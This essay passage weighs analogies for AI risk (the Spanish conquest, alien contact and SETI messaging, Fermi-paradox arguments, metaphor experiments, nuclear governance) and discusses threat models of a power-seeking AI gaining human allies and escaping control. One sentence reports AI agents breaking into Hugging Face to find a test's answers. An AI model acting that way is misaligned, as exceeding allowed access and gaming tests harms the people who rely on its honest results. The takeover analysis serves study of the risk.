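Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His men had steel, horses and guns, but these alone were not enough. Tens of thousands of fighters from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs joined the siege. Smallpox had also reached the capital in 1520 and killed much of its population, including the emperor, Cuitláhuac.

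Disease could ruin a people even without a conquest, so the visitors' intentions were a poor guide to the result of contact. The Space Review puts the loss of native population across the Americas at up to 90%. One reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that Hawaii lost 80 to 90% of its native people after contact, although their dealings with foreigners were almost entirely peaceful.

Of the three causes, disease applies least well to AI, because software doesn't carry germs. A system could help someone make a pathogen, but that would be a deliberate attack, and most of the deaths after 1492 came from infections that nobody had planned. Weapons apply in part, though Cortés brought his own and an AI system would initially depend on weapons that people had built and connected to it, as armies are beginning to do with autonomous drones.

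The role of local allies is the closest parallel to AI risk. An AI seeking power would not have to overcome all of humanity if some people expected to gain by helping it. A government that feared its rival more than its own AI might keep giving the AI more access, much as Tlaxcala sided with Cortés against its longtime enemy, the Aztecs.

Cortés's success shows that a small force can bring down a much larger society if that society is divided. It doesn't show how often this happens, and people tend to forget the failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four reached Mexico. The Norse gave up their settlement in Newfoundland within a few years. A fair reference class would include these expeditions as well as Cortés's. Even then it would tell us little about a machine's motives, because the people on all these expeditions were human.

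The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has spent years examining how SETI researchers use such history. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, Denning (2006) argues that because there are no data on alien civilisations, the wide range of opinion about them comes from different ways of reasoning about Earth. She finds that SETI scientists are more likely than historians to rely on a single analogy instead of comparing many cultures. Some who draw graphs of human progress seem to have chosen milestones that fit the curve they expected, then treated the curve as proof. But she doesn't conclude that scientists should leave the subject to historians, because the scientists' bold guesses make sense if a later discovery can test them.

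In *The History of Contact on Earth*, Denning (2010) asks whether past encounters are data or only illustrations that make a speech more vivid. She cites the meeting of the Aztecs and the Spanish as an event surrounded by myths. People who believe that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico alone will conclude that technology decides everything and miss the importance of allies.

The choice of historical episode can also reverse the conclusion. The astronomer Frank Drake, who ran the first modern search for alien signals, compared a message from aliens to the ancient texts whose rediscovery enriched Renaissance Europe. A group of historians and scientists cited in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* recommended focusing on how ideas pass between cultures rather than on physical encounters, and treating any analogy as a rough guide. For chatbots, which reach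 people through words, this is probably better advice than drawing lessons from Columbus, but it would be less useful for agents that can act on other computers.

### Would conquest be worth the trouble?

Hawking's nomads would need a reason to come here. In *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times*, the physicist Karl Svozil (2019) argues that a very advanced civilisation would gain little from conquering Earth. Its machines would work better than human slaves, and it could collect raw materials from uninhabited planets and rocks. Baum and colleagues suggest that a society capable of interstellar travel would already have solved its food and labour problems.

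This is a good answer to stories about aliens who come to steal metal or water, but it doesn't rule out aliens who attack because they see us as a future threat. It is also much less reassuring about AI. Aliens would pass many uninhabited worlds on their way here, whereas a superintelligence would start on Earth, where the nearest resources it could use would be our power stations and chip factories, and the people running them could switch it off.

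### Sending messages to the stars

SETI researchers mostly listen, but some people also want to send messages, which is called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). They have to decide whether to transmit without knowing if anyone is listening or how a listener would respond.

Early senders gave the matter little thought. Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* describes the first deliberate, powerful radio message, which a Soviet radar in Crimea transmitted in November 1962. It spelled "MIR", "LENIN" and "USSR" in Morse code. The operators were bouncing it off Venus, but scientists realised decades later that it was also heading for a star about 2,100 light years away.

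Supporters of messaging argue that contact could bring enormous benefits, and that silence offers little protection because our broadcasts have been leaking into space for about a century. Opponents reply that a beam aimed at a star is much easier to detect than stray television signals. The Nobel-winning astronomer Martin Ryle opposed sending messages for fear of an attack, and the geographer Jared Diamond called astronomers who wanted to send them naive, "even dangerous". Baum and colleagues take a middle position and would limit first messages to simple mathematics, because details of human biology might help a hostile listener design a weapon.

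In 2015 a group that included Elon Musk and the writer David Brin called for nobody to send a message to extraterrestrials until there had been a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion. Two years later, METI International sent one anyway, to a star about 12 light years away.

The transmission broke no law. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' declaration of principles for SETI, first issued in 1989 and revised in 2010, nobody should answer a confirmed alien signal without international consultation. But the declaration is voluntary and concerns replies, so it barely applies to people who transmit first. Researchers have since drafted a newer version.

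A voluntary rule on sending messages to extraterrestrials is weak because the most optimistic group can decide for everyone. Suppose ten groups have a suitable transmitter, and each has an independent 10% chance of concluding that a message is safe and sending it. The chance that at least one will send it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though each group will probably decide against it. The same problem arises with AI if any one of several companies can build a dangerous system.

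The case for waiting is fairly strong for messages, because we can still send one later but can't recall it once sent. We would also learn nothing from sending it for a long time, since a reply from 50 light years away would arrive at least a century after we sent the message. Waiting does have a downside if the aliens would have helped us, but this generation would be unlikely to receive much of that help.

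Delaying AI has greater drawbacks than delaying a message to extraterrestrials, because people could soon benefit from better medicine or cheaper goods, and developers lose money by waiting. A voluntary rule failed to stop a small organisation from sending such a message, even though it had little to gain. Companies that expect to make a fortune from AI are therefore unlikely to obey a voluntary rule for long unless their rivals do too.

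But profit also makes some controls easier. A company selling AI has customers, offices and bank accounts, so a government can inspect or fine it. It needs chips and electricity that others can withhold. AI developers get results quickly, whereas people who send messages to extraterrestrials may never learn whether they did harm. The messaging dispute is therefore good evidence that voluntary restraint is fragile, but not that binding rules would fail.

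### Does a silent universe tell us anything about AI?

One argument about aliens and AI begins with the fact that astronomers have looked for signs of other civilisations for more than sixty years and found none. This is puzzling because the Galaxy is so old. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. The conflict between this lack of signs and the expectation that other civilisations exist is the Fermi paradox. The economist Robin Hanson uses the name "Great Filter" for whatever prevents nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation.

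The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI could be the filter. He expects civilisations to develop superintelligence before they can settle other planets, and so to have nowhere to survive if it turns on them. His calculation uses the Drake equation, which in shortened form is

*N* = *a* × *b* × *L*.

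*N* is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that we could hear by radio, *a* is the number of planets suitable for life that form each year, *b* is the fraction of them that produce such a civilisation, and *L* is how many years it lasts. Garrett assumes that *a* is about 0.1 and, optimistically, that *b* is also 0.1. If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, *N* is only one or two, which is consistent with our not having detected any signals.

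But other values fit just as well. Garrett notes that biologists often put *b* many orders of magnitude lower. If *b* is one in a million, *N* is only 0.1 even if civilisations last a million years. Ivliev cites work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, who found that the biological uncertainties are large enough that we could plausibly be alone.

Even if technology destroys most civilisations, that technology need not be AI. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers a civilisation in which a million people or groups each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying it. The total risk is about 0.1% a year, which would end half of all such civilisations within about 700 years. After 56,000 years, one in 10^24 would be left, and the visible universe has only about 10^24 stars.

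Garrett's argument has a further problem, because an AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel. Hanson remarked that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis (2015) argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* that the more confident someone is that runaway AI is the main danger to civilisations like ours, the more they should expect such civilisations to be rare, since otherwise we would see the machines or already be dead.

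His argument still holds in one scenario he describes, in which AI in weapons systems escalates a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines, leaving nothing to spread. But this danger doesn't require superintelligence, so it is closer to the risks of autonomous weapons than to a machine takeover.

| What usually happens elsewhere | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
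| Technical civilisations almost never arise | Nothing, however dangerous AI is |
| A war destroys both people and machines | Nothing, or a brief signal |
| AI replaces its makers and expands | Machines |
| Civilisations control their AI and expand | Machines, perhaps with their makers |

We would expect to see nearly the same things in the sky under either of the last two rows. The lack of any detected signs of extraterrestrials is therefore evidence that neither case is common, but it hardly helps us decide whether AI would obey its makers.

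Alien machines might exist without our seeing them. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses Hanson's model of fast-expanding aliens. If they start a million light years away and spread at 99% of the speed of light, their light will reach us only about 10,000 years before they do. Ivliev thinks advanced civilisations would send small, quiet probes rather than build anything enormous, though he expects some of the probes would be near us. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes Martin Rees and Livio's suggestion that intelligent machines might not want to expand at all. These explanations allow for AI often destroying civilisations even though we see no machines, but they also make the silence weaker evidence, because machines that served their makers could be equally hard to see.

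### An argument for worrying less

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Shmi, uses the silence from extraterrestrials to argue that an AI takeover is unlikely. The post disputes Scott Alexander's reasoning about trends. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) accepts that all exponential growth eventually slows, but objects to treating this as a reason to expect AI to level off before it becomes very capable.

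Shmi starts from two rules of thumb, that trends usually continue and that humanity isn't special. If AI's growth continued long enough, it would visibly alter planets or stars. If we are typical, this should already have happened in many places, yet we see no sign of it. Shmi concludes that either we are unusual or something stops the growth first. Humanity's energy use has grown about ten-million-fold so far, and Shmi expects the limit to come before it grows by a similar factor again.

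The argument's main weakness is that an AI could kill everyone without using more energy than people use today, so a limit that stopped it from rebuilding a star would come far too late to help us. Shmi replied to a similar objection that an AI which took over the Earth would be unlikely to stop before it became visible from far away. This reply relies on a guess about a superintelligence's motives, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

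Another reader pointed out that we also see no civilisations that built AI safely and then expanded, so the same reasoning would make a good outcome look unlikely too. This reader thought it better to conclude that humanity is unusual after all. A third noted that the best star catalogue covers only about 1% of the stars in our galaxy, and that astronomers have searched far fewer for heat from giant alien structures.

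Katja Grace reaches a more formal version of Shmi's conclusion in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is a rule that favours theories on which more observers are in our situation. Suppose two theories seem equally likely. On the first, civilisations like ours soon produce an AI that fills the reachable universe, so only one civilisation ever gets to our stage. On the second, they don't produce such an AI, and 1,000 civilisations get to our stage. SIA then favours the second theory by 1,000 to one. A rival rule treats us as a random member of some group of observers. It can support either theory, depending on whether the group includes AI systems, and astronomical observations can't tell us which rule to use.

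People have also drawn opposite policies from the silence. Garrett wants governments to regulate AI quickly and humanity to settle other planets, though he doubts that effective regulation is possible. The economist Wim Naudé draws on the idea that civilisations stay quiet for fear of attack, and recommends speeding up AI as a precaution. Both start from the same failure to detect aliens, so their disagreement must come from their other assumptions. If astronomers found machines still running long after their makers had died out, the reference class for superintelligence would have its first case, but astronomers would still need to find out whether the machines had killed their makers.

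## Do analogies change how people and governments judge AI risk?

A bad analogy does little harm if nobody's judgement depends on it. Comparisons with aliens, brains and bombs are common in debates about AI, but there is much less evidence that they change what people believe or what governments do. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments about crime.

### Where a comparison can affect policy

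*AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI in five groups. They describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Some suggest a policy, as when thinking of AI as a product brings product-safety rules to mind. The alien comparison emphasises that AI is inhuman, incomprehensible and possibly deceptive, which gives regulators much less guidance.

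Maas argues that a metaphor can influence which inventions people pay for, which harms researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies officials consider, and how legislators and judges treat the technology.

The effect of analogies is easiest to trace in court, because judges publish their reasons. In the mid-2000s, American judges hearing censorship cases about search engines tended to compare them to newspaper editorials. This comparison favoured the search companies, because American law gives editors wide freedom over what they print. Lawyers are now arguing over similar comparisons for AI. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Some critics of the lawsuits instead compare such a program to an inspector who measures every picture, a comparison that would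 make the training lawful. A published judgment doesn't prove that the analogy decided the case, since the judge may have chosen it to suit a conclusion already reached.

Elsewhere, the effect of analogies is mostly assumed. The US military long described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas reports that this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But attacks on its networks would have given the Pentagon a reason to create such a command whatever it called the internet. Maas's examples include no law, agency or ruling that came from comparing AI to aliens.

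Definitions can also work like metaphors. Maas cites a study which found that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. The study suggested that the policymakers' definition might draw their attention to future threats. If so, the choice of definition could lead them to prioritise the risk of superintelligence over present dangers before anyone had compared the two, but this effect is also presumed.

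### Crime as a beast or a virus

To isolate a metaphor's effect on people's decisions, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics.

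In further experiments, changing one word, "beast", to "virus" produced a similar gap. The gap disappeared when participants gave a synonym for one of those words and then read a report with no metaphor, so having a beast in mind was not enough. It also disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use a metaphor to interpret whatever they read next. If they are right, and the same applies to writing about AI, an article that opens by comparing AI to an alien fleet will influence its readers more than one that ends with the comparison.

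In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up from 2013, the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it afterwards.

Other researchers then failed to find the effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The researchers added a version that called crime just "a problem", and versions that left out other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the one about the city's weakened defences. The choice of metaphor made no difference. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth much larger.

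The reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), depended on the classification of neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies that participants could choose. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated these programmes at 59 in the earlier research but at only 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, the expected effect returned in both their new data and the data from the fourth experiment. When they counted them as enforcement, the combined data showed the opposite effect. They had a good reason to reclassify the policy, because separate participants had supplied the ratings, but the result is fragile because it reverses when one answer changes category.

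| Experiment | Enforcement, beast group | Enforcement, virus group |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, students propose solutions | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, metaphor reduced to one word | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, people choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, the same, with the metaphor at the end | 31% | 36% |
| 2014 data from both teams, after reclassification | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| 2015 reply, choice of two policies | 61.0% | 53.4% |

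The experiment in the last row left out the disputed policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a statistically significant result (*p* = 0.039), but they tested whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. The two groups differed by 7.6 percentage points. With 521 participants, the margin of error on that difference is about 8.5 points either way, so chance could explain it.

Christmann and Göhring (2016) also got mixed results in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, a small study of 115 people. They found the effect only after excluding the 26% of answers that combined reform and enforcement equally. The difference was not significant when they analysed the data as in the original study.

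A metaphor can therefore probably change people's preferences, but not by much. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. But in their last experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats preferred enforcement, a gap nearly three times as large as the gap between people given different metaphors.

None of these experiments tested an alien framing of AI, and the experiments on extinction headlines compared topics rather than metaphors. Metaphors could have a larger effect on views of AI than on views of crime, because most people have firmer opinions about policing than about superintelligence. To test the alien framing directly, researchers could give everyone the same facts about AI and randomly assign them to read a comparison to an alien fleet, a comparison to a new colleague or no comparison. Participants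 would then estimate the chance of catastrophe and say what the government should do. Researchers would need about 660 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.6-point gap in support for a policy.

### The comparisons people choose for themselves

Scientists and writers may compare AI to aliens more than the public does. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups until 20 remained.

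The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). About 1% of people compared AI to a god, and 0.5% to a thief. None of the 20 groups of answers is for aliens, and the nearest, "unexplored realm" (2%), includes outer space but covers places rather than visitors. Some people may still have mentioned aliens, since about a tenth of the answers fitted no group and others may have been counted under robots. The question was also about how AI works, so someone who fears superintelligence could sensibly answer that today's AI works like a calculator.

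Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but in most months fewer than 2% of participants were 65 or older, compared with about a fifth of American adults.

The metaphors were only weakly connected with trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding measures of how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI sound raised it to 21%. The results for willingness to use AI were similar. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. The survey can't show whether the metaphor or the trust came first, because someone who already distrusts AI has a reason to call it a thief. Respondents also judged whether AI was accurate, beneficial and safe to use, not whether it could cause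 a catastrophe.

The result for "god" suggests that comparing AI to something with superhuman power may not frighten people. During the survey period, answers that made AI sound human became 34% more common. People increasingly described AI as a teacher, a friend or an assistant, which is almost the opposite of Hinton's alien invaders.

Comparing AI to a mind has its own risks. In "The metaphors of artificial intelligence", a 2024 article in *Science*, Melanie Mitchell, who has also criticised the focus on extinction, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to us. She is mainly concerned about people treating a language model as an individual mind. She warns that such metaphors affect how far people trust AI, how scientists study it and how the law treats it. In copyright disputes, for instance, companies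 have compared training a model on books to a person reading and learning from them.

AI agents would be hard to describe without any metaphors of mind, human or alien. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which people predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Whether or not OpenAI's agents had minds, saying that they were looking for the answers to a test helps explain why they broke into Hugging Face, while saying that they hated their makers would explain nothing they did.

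### AI as nuclear technology

In policy debates, the main alternative to the alien comparison is nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. Researchers who use the nuclear analogy can study real treaties, inspectors and failed negotiations, whereas alien contact has no such history.

One of the failures was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that countries hand over all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one of the works reviewed, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better, at a time when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If this explanation is right, a country is unlikely to sign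 a treaty on superintelligence that preserves its rival's lead.

Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord concluded from this that AI developers can't safely put off working out how to control a very powerful system until just before they build it, because secrets would leak and rivals close behind would leave them little time.

AI differs greatly from nuclear technology in the ways relevant here. Uranium is a physical material that inspectors can detect, but AI is software that people can copy. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. Countries also don't agree about the danger of AI as they broadly did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. For these reasons, most analyses that consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, stress the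 limits of the idea. Several researchers propose controlling advanced chips instead, since few companies can make them. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and governments can't use chip controls to recall a trained model that someone has already released.

Hatz argues that such differences needn't make the comparison useless, because we learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying its institutions. Hatz also values the analogy for making radical proposals respectable, since statesmen once seriously discussed giving up their nuclear monopoly. That benefit is more doubtful, because a famous precedent can make bad proposals respectable just as easily.

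For loss of control, the most important difference between a bomb and an AI is that a bomb has no goals and doesn't try to escape. The nuclear analogy is better for thinking about misuse and rivalry between governments, and the alien one for thinking about a system that acts against people's wishes. Neither can be used to calculate the probability of catastrophe. There is only one nuclear history to study, and the decades since 1945 would look much the same whether the controls were sound or people were lucky.

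### A procedure for using an analogy in a risk assessment

Barnett would prefer people to drop most analogies for AI, but those who keep using them can make them easier to check. Maas ends with questions to ask about any metaphor, including what it hides and which others would fit. Together with Chris Leong's proposal to pair each analogy with a rival, they suggest four steps:

1. Name the claim that the analogy is supposed to support.
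2. Give a rival analogy, preferably one chosen by someone who doubts the claim.
3. List the differences between each analogy and AI that would change the conclusion.
4. Restate the claim without any analogy, and add a date or probability wherever the argument depends on one.

Someone who says "Superintelligence is like an alien invasion fleet ten years away, so we must prepare now" is claiming that governments and companies should already be spending money and effort on preparation.

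A sceptic might suggest nuclear fission in 1939 as an alternative to the alien contact analogy. Physicists then knew that a bomb might be possible, but not whether anyone could build one.

The alien fleet is certain to come, hostile by definition and impossible to call off. Nobody has established any of these things about superintelligence. The physicists' situation is closer to that of superintelligence on the first and last points, because a bomb was uncertain and people could decide whether to build it. But a bomb would not act on its own, so their experience can't show how hard it would be to control a machine that does.

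Without the analogies, the claim might read: "Developers may build superintelligence within about ten years, although expert forecasts imply that even AGI has only about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039. Nobody has shown how to keep such a system under control. Governments and companies should therefore fund research on control now and agree in advance how they would slow development if that research fell behind."

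This version is less frightening than the fleet, but a sceptic can dispute the date and still agree that the research is worth funding.
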